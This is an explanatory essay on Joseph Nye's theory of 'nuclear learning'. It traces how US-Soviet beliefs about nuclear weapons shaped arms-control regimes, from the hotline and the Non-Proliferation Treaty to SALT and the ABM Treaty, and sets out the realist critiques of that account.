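# Joseph Nye's "nuclear learning" and its lessons for governing AI

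## What Nye argued in 1987

Nuclear learning is a change in governments' beliefs about nuclear weapons that comes from study or experience and alters their policies or how they define their interests. The American political scientist Joseph Nye set out the idea in a 1987 article about the United States and the Soviet Union. He thought the two governments had learned more about some nuclear problems than about others, and that this learning had helped them agree on limited sets of rules. Some people who work on AI now hope rival states could learn to manage it in a similar way.

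Nye, who died on 6 May 2025, taught at Harvard for his whole career apart from periods in government, his co-author Keohane (2025) recalls in *Joseph S. Nye Jr*. From 1977 to 1979 he was a deputy undersecretary of state under President Jimmy Carter, in charge of policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. He was directing Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs when the article came out. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, he preferred to call himself a "liberal realist".

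### Regimes in a military rivalry

In the 1980s most scholars explained relations between the United States and the Soviet Union through realism, the theory that states' behaviour follows mainly from power and the lack of any authority above them. Liberal theorists, including Nye and Keohane, had developed ideas about shared rules and learning, but had applied them mostly to trade and money. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) called this split unfortunate because each theory could contribute to the other's subject.

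Nye used the liberal idea of a regime, which the political scientist Stephen Krasner defined as a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow on a given issue. A regime need not be an organisation or even a written treaty. In the case of the spread of nuclear weapons, one principle is that more nuclear states mean more danger, and one norm is that nobody should help another country to build a bomb. A ban on exporting certain equipment without inspections is a rule, and a regular meeting of exporters to settle doubtful cases is a procedure. Nye did not think the distinctions between the four mattered much. He saw them as levels of abstraction that overlap in practice, and he agreed with Keohane that it is simpler to speak of broad and specific injunctions.

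Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states obey rules nobody can enforce largely because of the information that regimes provide. Governments often pass up agreements that would benefit them because they fear the other side will cheat. A regime makes cheating easier to notice and gives everyone the same definition of it, so the injured parties can respond themselves.

A security regime restrains states in military matters. This is harder to achieve than restraint in trade, because a government that trusts the wrong state may lose a war rather than just money. Robert Jervis, a scholar of international security, added the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make its neighbours less safe, and they respond in kind. *Explaining the Long Peace*, a 2011 article by Doğan that draws heavily on Nye, lists the four conditions that Jervis thought a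 security regime requires. The great powers must want one. Each must believe that the others value mutual security as it does. None can believe that expansion is the best way to become safe. All must regard war and pursuing security alone as costly.

Jervis doubted that the superpowers had such a regime, even after decades without a war between them. In his view "narrow and quite short run self-interest" could account for most of their restraint. The precedents they had set were neither clear nor binding, and states drop rules when their power or interests change.

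Nye conceded that no overall regime governed the US-Soviet rivalry, and he did not claim that Washington and Moscow had agreed on how to conduct it. But he objected to treating security as a single issue. He wrote that the relationship was better seen as a "patchwork quilt", with agreed rules on some issues and none on others. He picked out five nuclear issues: the destructive power of the weapons, control problems (accidents and unauthorised use), proliferation, arms race stability (when neither side gains much by building more or newer weapons) and the structure of each side's deterrent forces.

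Alexander George, who studied crises between the superpowers, also preferred to divide the security relationship into many issues. Nye cited a 1986 paper by Condoleezza Rice, later Secretary of State, on the strategic arms talks as a "limited security regime". He also noted that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had used the word "regime" in 1985, when he praised the non-proliferation regime as an "effective instrument of peace". Public praise is easy to give, however, and does not show that the regime restrained anyone.

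Jervis's objection can still be raised about each part of the relationship after it is divided up. Perhaps each superpower kept its nuclear technology from other countries purely out of self-interest and would have done so without a regime. To answer this, Nye had to explain where interests come from. Most of Jervis's conditions concern what governments want and believe. If experience can change those wants and beliefs, then self-interest is part of what needs explaining, and learning could lead to a regime.

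### Simple and complex learning

Nye distinguished two kinds of learning. In simple learning, a government uses new information to choose better means while its goals stay the same. In complex learning, it uses new information to revise its goals or their order of priority. He took the distinction from Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations correct their mistakes and called the two kinds single-loop and double-loop learning. In the usual illustration, a thermostat that switches the heating on when a room falls below 20 degrees is doing single-loop learning, while a person who asks whether the room should be at 20 degrees is doing double-loop learning.

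A note in the article gives a small example of simple learning. The US Air Force wanted to put missiles on trains, and one option was garrison basing, in which the trains wait at military bases and move onto the railways in a crisis. A Pentagon official told Nye in a 1987 interview that the Air Force finally decided this might be safe enough after watching the Soviets do the same with their new SS-24 missile. The learning was simple because the Air Force had wanted mobile missiles all along and changed its mind only about a way of basing them. The evidence is a single interview, but the case shows that rivals can learn from each other without negotiating, and that the result need not be disarmament or even restraint.

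A government that has always put numerical superiority first would show complex learning, by contrast, if a frightening crisis convinced it that avoiding accidental war matters more. It might then accept limits on its own forces that it would have refused before, even if it had discovered no new weapon and faced the same rival.

Strictly speaking, only people have beliefs, so "the Soviet Union learned" is shorthand. An official may change her mind but have no influence. An organisation can be said to learn when the new belief becomes part of its training, plans and routines, so that newcomers act on it without having lived through the experience that led to it. For a government to learn, the belief must also reach people with the power to set policy, and they must prevail over colleagues who disagree.

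Nye had worked on this problem in office. In a filmed interview, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987), he described a large international study of nuclear fuel that the Carter administration had launched. He said its main purpose was to move the subject from atomic energy ministries, which were close to their industries and "thought everything was fine", to foreign ministers and presidents. He wanted different people in other governments to start thinking about plutonium, though he did not expect those governments to adopt the American view of it.

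### From experience to rules and back

Nye's central claim was that learning and regimes affect each other. Experience changes what officials believe, and their new beliefs change how they see their country's interests. Rules that nobody wanted earlier then become possible. Once the rules exist, governments exchange information and form habits under them, and so learn more.

Nye's account of the 1970s nuclear trade in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview illustrates each of these steps. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, and the United States held that India had broken the spirit of their agreement by using American-supplied materials for it. Exporting countries had reason to rethink what they were selling. But France had a contract to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. French officials told the Americans that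 the plant was for peaceful purposes and that cancelling the contract would damage France's reputation as a reliable exporter.

In July 1977 Nye went to Paris with intelligence that Pakistan was trying to build a bomb. He had persuaded the intelligence agencies to remove anything that would reveal how they got it. He remembered a key French official replying that, if this was true, France would have to change its position. In September the supplier countries, including France and the Soviet Union, agreed on common guidelines to stop competing by offering the most dangerous equipment. The following year the Americans found that Pakistan was pursuing a different route, enriching uranium in centrifuges. Nye flew to London and then to other capitals, where he and fellow members of the suppliers' group worked out what Pakistan was buying and from whom. They slowed the purchases, although he admitted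 the system was not "leak-proof".

Nye insisted that information, not American pressure, had changed French policy. He delivered that information himself, so readers may want to hear the French side before accepting his account. It is also unclear whether the learning was simple or complex. It was simple if French leaders had always cared more about stopping a Pakistani bomb than about the contract and only lacked a fact, and complex if they came to rank security above exports for the first time. Nye's remark that the French "learned that they had an interest in security terms" suggests complex learning, but the change of policy would look the same from outside either way.

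Learning can also stall or reverse. Governments may draw different lessons from the same event, and so may officers in the same army. Nye quotes a Soviet general, Talenskii, who concluded in 1965 that there was "no more dangerous illusion" than the belief that thermonuclear war could still serve politics. But Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament". Their influence on Soviet policy depended on rank, patronage and the needs of the armed forces as well as on the strength of their arguments.

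How such lessons become policy depends on the political system, according to research reviewed in *Back from the Brink* (Weil 2011), an undergraduate thesis on the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Where a few people hold power, a leader who accepts a new idea can quickly make it policy, but such leaders may be less willing to listen. Supporters of a new idea have to win the argument against competing ideas, both in public and inside the bureaucracy, when power is more widely shared.

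Leaders also leave, and their successors may not have had the experience that taught them. Putting a lesson into law is one protection against this. Nye had left his post by the spring of 1979, when the United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its enrichment programme, and he told the American Archive of Public Broadcasting that legislation had required the cut. While in office, he had argued that Congress was writing the rules too rigidly. Yet the United States renewed the aid after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Nye regretted that it had not tied the money more clearly to limits on Pakistan's nuclear work. Another goal had become more urgent, even though officials could still remember that proliferation was dangerous.

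### Cooperation without a change of goals

Rivals can also cooperate without learning anything about what they want. The standard demonstration is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which Robert Axelrod made famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), one of the works Nye cites. Suppose two states each decide, in every round, whether to restrain their forces or build more. The numbers are how much each state values the outcome, with the first state's payoff listed first.

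| | Second state restrains | Second state builds |
|---|---|---|
| **First state restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First state builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two rivals play only once, both build, because each scores higher by building whatever the other does. A player who builds scores 5 instead of 3 if the other shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if the other builds. Both therefore score 1, but each would have scored 3 if both had shown restraint.

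Repetition can change this. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state puts on the next round compared with the present one. It is low if leaders are impatient or expect the contest to end soon. Suppose also that each state threatens permanent retaliation: it will restrain its forces until the other builds, and after that it will build for ever. A state that keeps to restraint gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good when

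3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to *w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At exactly 0.5 both courses are worth 6. At 0.8 restraint is worth 15 and cheating only 9, while at 0.25 cheating wins by about 5.3 to 4. Even a high weight guarantees nothing, since two states that both expect the other to build will go on building.

The threshold also depends on how quickly states detect cheating. If a state can build for two rounds before its rival notices, it collects 5 twice, and *w* must be at least about 0.71 for restraint to hold. This supports Keohane's point about information, because a regime that exposes cheating sooner lets less patient rivals cooperate.

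Neither state has changed its goals. Each would still prefer to build while the other holds back, and refrains only because of the consequences. The states may do some simple learning, for instance by finding out that the rival does retaliate. A realist can accept this calculation, so a record of superpower restraint cannot by itself establish that complex learning took place.

Complex learning would change the numbers in the table. If a government decides that a lead in weapons is worth less than it had thought, so that the prize for building alone falls from 5 to 4, the threshold drops from one half to one third. If the prize falls to 2.5, below the 3 that mutual restraint brings, the government no longer wants to cheat a rival that restrains itself, even in a single round. It would still build if it expected the rival to build, because 1 is better than 0. It would therefore need good evidence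 of the rival's intentions, and the threat of retaliation would matter much less.

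## The case that the superpowers learned to manage nuclear risk

Restraint alone cannot prove that a government changed its goals, so the case for learning rests on what officials believed before and after particular events. The evidence that they learned is fairly good on the destructive power of the weapons, their control and proliferation, but thinner on the arms race and the design of each side's forces.

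### Destructive power

In the first years after 1945, the American and Soviet governments both treated the atomic bomb as a weapon they might well use. The historian David Holloway notes that President Harry Truman endorsed a policy paper on being ready for atomic warfare in September 1948. Stalin said publicly that the bomb could only frighten people with weak nerves, though two weeks after Hiroshima he had privately ordered a crash programme to build one.

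Neither side was ready to put the bomb under international control. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would police atomic energy and the Americans would give up their bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union rejected it as a ploy to preserve the American monopoly and proposed that everyone destroy their bombs first. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*, this disagreement became the usual pattern, with the Americans wanting inspection before disarmament and the Soviets wanting the reverse. Lenin's earlier dismissal of voluntary disarmament as a pacifist illusion also made agreement harder.

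The hydrogen bomb changed how leaders thought about nuclear war. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. The hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini in March 1954 had the force of 15 million tons, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. Winston Churchill said in 1955 that the atomic bomb had left war within human control but that the hydrogen bomb had "revolutionized" the foundation of human affairs.

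Nikita Khrushchev recalled a similar shock after he became Soviet party leader in 1953 and learned the facts about nuclear weapons. He "couldn't sleep for several days". He slept again once he decided that "we could never possibly use these weapons", though he added that the country must still be prepared. Nye quotes this in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011) as evidence of independent learning, in which rivals reach similar beliefs separately, before or without cooperating.

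The record from the time is better evidence than a leader's later account of his own wisdom. In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a new world war would destroy civilisation. Khrushchev and other rivals attacked him for it, and he had to back down. After winning the power struggle, Khrushchev took much the same position.

The rules that followed were unwritten. Nye lists no direct fighting, no use of nuclear weapons, communication during crises, and respect for each other's sphere of influence in Europe. Soviet pilots had fought Americans over Korea, but both governments kept quiet about it. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not jointly declare that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" until they met at Geneva in 1985, but Nye thought the taboo on using nuclear weapons was well established long before then. The Carnegie Endowment (2025)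 still thinks it prudent to reinforce their statement.

Fear of retaliation could explain much of this even if neither superpower changed its goals. But in a note, Nye quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thought American caution might have come more from officials' moral and public-relations worries than from fear of escalation.

### Control

A government wants its nuclear weapons never to go off without an order and always to go off when it gives one. The physicist Ashton Carter (1985) called these negative and positive control. The two goals conflict, because a lock that stops a rogue officer may also stop a loyal one who has been ordered to fire.

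In the 1950s the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, cared mostly about being able to strike in time. Its head, General Curtis LeMay, told Robert Sprague, a civilian adviser, in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack he would destroy them on the ground. Sprague objected that this was not national policy. "It's my policy," LeMay replied. "That's what I'm going to do." An unauthorised war could therefore start through a senior commander's deliberate plan, as well as through insanity or technical failure.

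Machines also caused problems. In October 1960 a new American radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and the warning system reported a missile attack. Officers doubted the report partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. Late that year members of Congress toured NATO bases and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft with only one American sentry guarding them.

One remedy was the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until its crew enters a code held by a higher headquarters. Later versions were built deep inside the warhead and disabled it after several wrong codes. Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, and American officials described the idea publicly within months, hoping that Moscow would copy it. The Soviet Union had its own precautions and at first stored many warheads apart from their missiles.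 The US Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War because it worried that they might prevent it from firing the missiles when ordered.

The Cuban missile crisis turned slow communication between the superpowers from a technical worry into a political one. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and Kennedy blockaded the island. After almost two weeks Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to take American missiles out of Turkey. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Two days later he had his acceptance read out on Radio Moscow because the normal channels were too slow.

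The two governments agreed on a hotline the following June, and it opened on 30 August 1963. It used teleprinters, not telephones, to send text between the Pentagon and Moscow over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language and the other side translated. Text gave leaders a record and a little time to think, and it avoided the mistakes an interpreter might make in a live conversation.

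Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship. Without that message, Soviet officers might have concluded that the United States was joining the war. Leaders used the hotline again during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. It could not guarantee calm, since the United States still put its forces on alert around the world in 1973.

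In the early 1970s the superpowers adopted two more confidence-building measures, steps that lower the risk of misreading a rival. Under the accidents agreement of September 1971, each government promised to keep improving its safeguards, to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and to give advance notice before testing missiles that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other.

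The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with the more ordinary danger of American and Soviet warships shadowing and blocking each other. They had done this for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review complaints.

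Nye listed control of nuclear weapons among the issues on which the two governments came to share beliefs, and he attributed this to their experience of false alarms and accidents. Most of this looks like simple learning, because neither government had wanted an accidental war and each found better ways to avoid one. The locks on the weapons come closer to complex learning, since a military that accepts them gives up some readiness to fire in exchange for safety.

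### Proliferation

Both governments at first made nuclear proliferation worse. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a programme to export civilian nuclear technology. In his 1987 filmed interview, now held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Nye said that Washington hoped the exports would give it leverage over the buyers. It also wanted to show a benign side of nuclear energy, because Soviet campaigning against nuclear weapons threatened its ability to defend Europe with them. The Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb in 1957 but broke the promise in 1959. China tested its own bomb in 1964.

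Atoms for Peace created a lobby for the nuclear industry. US civilian bodies set up to control the atom came to put promoting the industry ahead of security, and other exporting countries had their own industries to please. Nye thought the programme's effects helped supply India with material for its 1974 explosion and helped justify French and German sales to Pakistan and Brazil.

By 1960, officials in Washington feared that as many as twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons within five to fifteen years. Miller writes in *The Rise and Decline of Global Nuclear Order?* that Moscow dreaded this outcome too, and that the shared fear led the two superpowers to cooperate even in the darker days of the Cold War.

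A ban on testing was one way to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The two superpowers and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, but they could not agree on how to verify a ban, and the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961. The Cuban missile crisis restarted the effort. Kennedy made a conciliatory speech at American University in June 1963, and by August the three governments had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes without on-site inspectors. Kennedy and Khrushchev both defended the treaty partly as a way to slow proliferation.

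The next obstacle was West Germany. The United States was planning a NATO fleet with nuclear weapons under shared control, and Soviet leaders opposed anything that might bring the Germans closer to a bomb. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) shows how American and Soviet officials resolved the dispute between 1964 and 1966. The Americans dropped the fleet but kept their existing arrangements with NATO allies, and West Germany got no independent nuclear force.

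That deal opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Five nuclear states kept their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament and not to pass the weapons on. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections in return for the right to use civilian nuclear technology.

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Nye recalled that the American supply agreement was worded so loosely that each side could read it as it liked. In response to that failure, exporters agreed on supplier guidelines in 1977 and published them in 1978. During the negotiations, Soviet officials wanted to hold out longer than the Americans for a rule that buyers must open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, but they gave way because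 France would never have agreed.

Some of the learning came from research rather than crises. After the oil embargo of 1973, many governments expected uranium to run short and planned to burn plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. Nye and his colleagues argued in a study sponsored by the Ford Foundation that high prices would lead people to mine more uranium. President Jimmy Carter accepted the argument in 1977 and halted a half-built American plant for extracting plutonium, since he could hardly ask other countries to stop extracting it while the United States went ahead.

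Probably the clearest sign of a shared interest also came in the summer of 1977, when Soviet officials told the Americans that Soviet satellites had spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites then found the site, and Washington pressed South Africa not to test.

Nye credited the superpowers with discovering by the mid-1960s, well before they agreed to limit their own arsenals, that they shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. This was an easier case, though, because neither superpower had to give up any of its own weapons, and McDonnell finds that nuclear cooperation works best when neither rival expects the other to gain more from it.

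### Arms race stability

Both governments long believed that more weapons made them safer and that missile defences could only help. Each wanted enough missiles that some would survive a first strike and could be used to retaliate. Each also aimed at the other's missiles, so each new missile gave the other side another target. Because missiles took years to build, planners prepared for the worst that the enemy might have by the time new ones were ready.

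Policymakers drew conflicting lessons from the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev came out of it wanting agreements. But a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American negotiator that his country would never again be caught in such a weak position, and the Soviet missile force grew enormously over the next decade.

There is a good case that the superpowers learned from each other about missile defence. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that defences would speed up the arms race, because the other side would add missiles to overwhelm them. Kosygin replied indignantly that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites and, after 1974, to one. Soviet leaders may have accepted McNamara's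 logic, but they may also have feared that the Americans would build the better system. The treaty is consistent with both explanations.

The superpowers also came to accept surveillance from above. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph it from the air. Moscow turned him down within two weeks. In the 1972 agreements, both governments promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to verify the other's compliance. Doğan reports Gaddis's view that satellite reconnaissance did more than anything else to prevent dangerous misperceptions between the superpowers.

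The talks themselves spread knowledge. Soviet generals complained that the Americans kept discussing military secrets in front of civilians in the Soviet delegation who had never heard them. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, welcomed the contact and hoped it would make Soviet officers "something more than just martinets".

The superpowers failed to limit MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a separate target. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads, so each side could add warheads without adding launchers.

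Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos. An attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it, so the pair has a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.2² = 0.96). If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker can fire all 1,000 missiles at 500 silos and destroy about 480, which leaves it with none and its victim with 520. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker needs only 667 missiles to cover all 1,000 silos. It destroys about 960, keeps 333 missiles and leaves the victim with around 40. Striking first now looks rewarding, although neither side has built more missiles. In reality, submarines and bombers would have survived to retaliate, but planners on both sides still worried about their silos.

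A Senate committee warned American officials about MIRVs in March 1970, when it asked for a halt to testing. But the United States did not want to give up its large lead, and the Soviet Union did not want to stop before it had caught up. A ban would also have been hard to verify, because satellite images showed how many silos there were but not how many warheads each missile carried. The Americans deployed their first MIRVs that summer. The Soviets tested theirs in 1973, and their larger missiles could carry more warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder a few years earlier about a world with MIRVs.

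Nye listed the expense and volatility of the arms race among the lessons both governments learned, but he thought the SALT agreements did little to control the number of weapons. The two arsenals kept growing until 1986, when, by Miller's figures, they held more than seventy thousand weapons.

### Force structure

The size of an arsenal also depends on what a government thinks its weapons are for. If their only purpose is to deter an attack by threatening retaliation, a few hundred that are sure to survive a first strike may be enough. Being able to fight and win a nuclear war takes far more. Weapons that could never be used would not deter anyone, so strategists kept looking for believable ways to use them, a problem Nye called the "usability paradox."

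The first unified American war plan, drawn up in 1960, would have dropped 2,164 megatons on the Soviet Union and China, even if China had taken no part in the war. Civilian strategists later designed smaller attack options as a form of bargaining, though Nye doubted that they would have looked small to the Soviets. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, counts more than 200 American and Soviet land-based nuclear exercises between 1950 and 1990, and finds that their intended messages rarely got through.

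Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so experience could not settle the argument over nuclear strategy. When a general pulled rank in a Pentagon debate over war plans, the young analyst Alain Enthoven answered, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Officials had at least been able to study real false alarms and foreign bomb programmes. Some predictions about the nuclear balance did fail. Kissinger warned in 1979 that American weakness would make Soviet risk-taking grow exponentially, and Nye says the opposite happened. But such failures did not end the dispute.

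Both governments spoke of "strategic stability," but *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of the talks that later led to the START I treaty, argues that they had competing ideas of what it meant and that each used its own to advance its proposals. Nye's 2011 list of the issues on which Soviet and American beliefs had converged included the other four but left out force structure.

### The order of events

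| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Stalin orders a crash programme |
| 1946 | The Baruch Plan fails |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests an atomic bomb |
| 1952–55 | Both countries test hydrogen bombs, and leaders on each side begin to doubt that anyone could win a nuclear war |
| 1955 | Moscow rejects Open Skies |
| 1958–61 | Both sides pause nuclear tests, until the Soviet Union resumes |
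| 1962 | Cuban missile crisis |
| 1963 | Hotline; partial test ban |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1971–72 | Accidents agreement, Incidents at Sea agreement, ABM Treaty and SALT I |
| 1974–78 | India's test, followed by the supplier guidelines |
| 1985 | Joint statement that a nuclear war cannot be won |

Nye wrote that the superpowers learned separately for more than two decades before that learning led to formal cooperation. That fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT I, but the hotline and the test ban came after eighteen years. Both governments had also signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on a continent where neither had much at stake. About two decades is a fair estimate for agreements that affected their main concerns.

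For most of that time, each government learned on its own, and not always at the same speed. Doğan, who accepts the learning account, dates the decisive American learning to the 1960s and the Soviet learning to the mid-1980s. The Soviet date is hard to reconcile with Khrushchev's sleepless nights, unless a leader can learn something his government does not.

Crises sped up agreements between the superpowers. The hotline and the test ban both came within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, after years of talks about testing had produced only a pause in tests. But officials had already worked on both ideas, and the crisis mainly gave leaders a reason to finish them.

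The superpowers then reached agreement one issue at a time, and a breakdown on one issue did not have to spread to the others. When the Soviet Union walked out of the Geneva talks on nuclear missiles in late 1983, American and Soviet naval officers kept holding their annual meetings about incidents at sea.

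## The case that power, competition and luck explain more than learning

Scholars who doubt the learning account mostly accept the events Nye relied on but explain them differently. Some think "learning" is too loose an idea to explain a policy. Others see the treaties as part of the arms race, or think the superpowers avoided war partly by luck. Since 2001 the doubters have also been able to cite treaties that ended.

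### What counts as learning

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reviewed research on Soviet and American policy and found five uses of the word "learning", some of them incompatible. In one, a government learns whenever experience changes its beliefs. In another, it learns only if it gets better at matching its means to its ends.

If only improvement counts as learning, a historian must decide which policy was right before deciding who learned. Supporters of the ABM Treaty will say that Moscow learned by signing it, while supporters of missile defence will say the opposite. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, therefore left accuracy out of his definition and counted mistaken lessons as learning, because they change policy too.

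The 1970s offer a likely example. Many American officials concluded from the Soviet missile programme that their own land-based missiles had become dangerously vulnerable, and Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, describes the massive American build-up that followed largely as a reaction to it. But Soviet engineers were struggling to make their multiple warheads accurate enough to destroy missile silos, according to *Negotiating Primacy*, and the Americans did not know this. Nye's definition of learning does not exclude such cases, so learning can speed up an arms race as well as slow it down.

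Learning is also hard to distinguish from adjustment to new incentives. Suppose a government gives up missile defences because its rival can now overwhelm them cheaply. Almost any government would do the same, so the rival's missiles explain the decision and beliefs add little. Levy called this structural adjustment. Beliefs add little even if officials revise their estimates perfectly with each new fact, because the facts then determine their beliefs. Levy also warned that leaders cite history to justify what they already want, and prefer experts who agree with them. Khrushchev changed his public position on nuclear war once he had beaten Malenkov, which fits that warning well.

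The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf has the best answer to this. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), he disputes the view of Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, that nuclear weapons are so obviously destructive that any leader who had them would be cautious. Knopf argues that leaders first have to learn the physical facts, which he calls factual learning, and then decide what follows from them, which he calls inferential learning. From the same facts, some people have concluded that the weapons must be abolished, others that neither side should be able to gain by striking first, and others that superiority is worth having. If the facts permit all three conclusions, they cannot explain a policy by themselves.

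Knopf argued in 2012 that the best definition of learning depends on the analyst's purpose, according to the journal issue's *Editor's Note* (2012). He thinks rivals learning similar lessons matters most for preventing nuclear war. A government that values stability is not much safer if its rival is looking for a way to win. Accidents and miscalculation remain possible even if both learn similar lessons.

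The superpowers do not do especially well on Knopf's test. In 1972 they signed a declaration of good conduct, the Basic Principles Agreement, along with the ABM Treaty, but they had different ideas of what they had agreed to. *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons* (1990), by the political scientist Steven Weber, notes that Soviet leaders called the declaration the main achievement of those years. American leaders thought it unimportant and valued the arms agreements.

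### Arms control as competition

A government may sign an arms treaty to get rid of weapons, to make war less tempting for both sides, or to limit a rival where it is strong. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds the last motive throughout the Nixon administration's papers on the ABM Treaty.

Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, expected American computing and electronics to produce a far better missile defence than the Soviets could build. They wanted a dozen sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase, which covered two, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Laird and Packard decided that Congress would not pay for more soon, so they backed a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same low level. When Congress later seemed willing to fund four sites, they asked for a treaty giving the United States four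 sites for every Soviet one.

Nixon settled for equal numbers, but the Pentagon kept the right to test and do research, and it got a clause that let either side withdraw. Henry Kissinger had told Nixon in 1969 that an agreement might bring equality at worst and "a U.S. edge at best". But the American negotiator, Gerard Smith, and the secretary of state, William Rogers, believed that missile defences were dangerous whichever side had them. The officials who shaped the treaty disagreed, so it does not show what the United States as a whole had learned.

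Brendan Green's broader argument in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) draws on about 20,000 pages of American documents. He disputes the theory that extra weapons become pointless once each side can retaliate after any attack. He argues that better sensors and more accurate missiles might take that ability away, so leaders had sound reasons to keep competing. They used treaties to cap the number of weapons, since Congress was reluctant to pay for more, and went on competing in technology. One of his documents records Defense Secretary James Schlesinger telling his British counterpart that an attraction of cruise missiles was that "they increase the problems of verification", meaning that they made arms limits harder to check.

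Green and Austin Long have argued elsewhere that American forces became good at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, and that Soviet leaders knew enough about this to worry. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press extend the point to all nuclear states in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). They think a secure ability to retaliate is hard to build and can be lost, so states have much the same reasons to compete as before 1945.

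The pattern continued in the 1980s. American officials estimated in 1980 that the Soviet Union kept 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, against 24 per cent for the United States. Any rule that treated those missiles as the most dangerous weapons would mainly restrict the Soviet Union. Reagan proposed such a rule in May 1982. He wanted to cut ballistic missile warheads by at least a third, allow only half of the remainder on land, and leave bombers and cruise missiles for later. His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had told him that he needed a dramatic proposal to take the momentum from the peace movement and put him "on the side of the Angels". At the time, the Americans thought as many as 650 Soviet land-based missiles would survive an American first strike, but the true figure was about 300. *Negotiating Primacy* concludes that the START I treaty of 1991 was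 much closer to the American idea of stability than to the Soviet one.

Green's critics think he overstates how fragile the balance was. In *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), Charles Glaser objects that Green also underestimates the armed forces' influence on arms control. Green replies that documents from three administrations repeatedly show civilian leaders making these decisions. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, wanted Green to give more weight to organisations and bureaucracies, according to the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*.

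The Soviet evidence partly supports Nye. Western observers often doubted that the Soviet military thought nuclear war unwinnable, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2* reported that the military had never accepted the idea. But according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials*, a 1968 Defence Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Retired officials have an interest in remembering themselves as prudent, but a study from the time is harder to dismiss.

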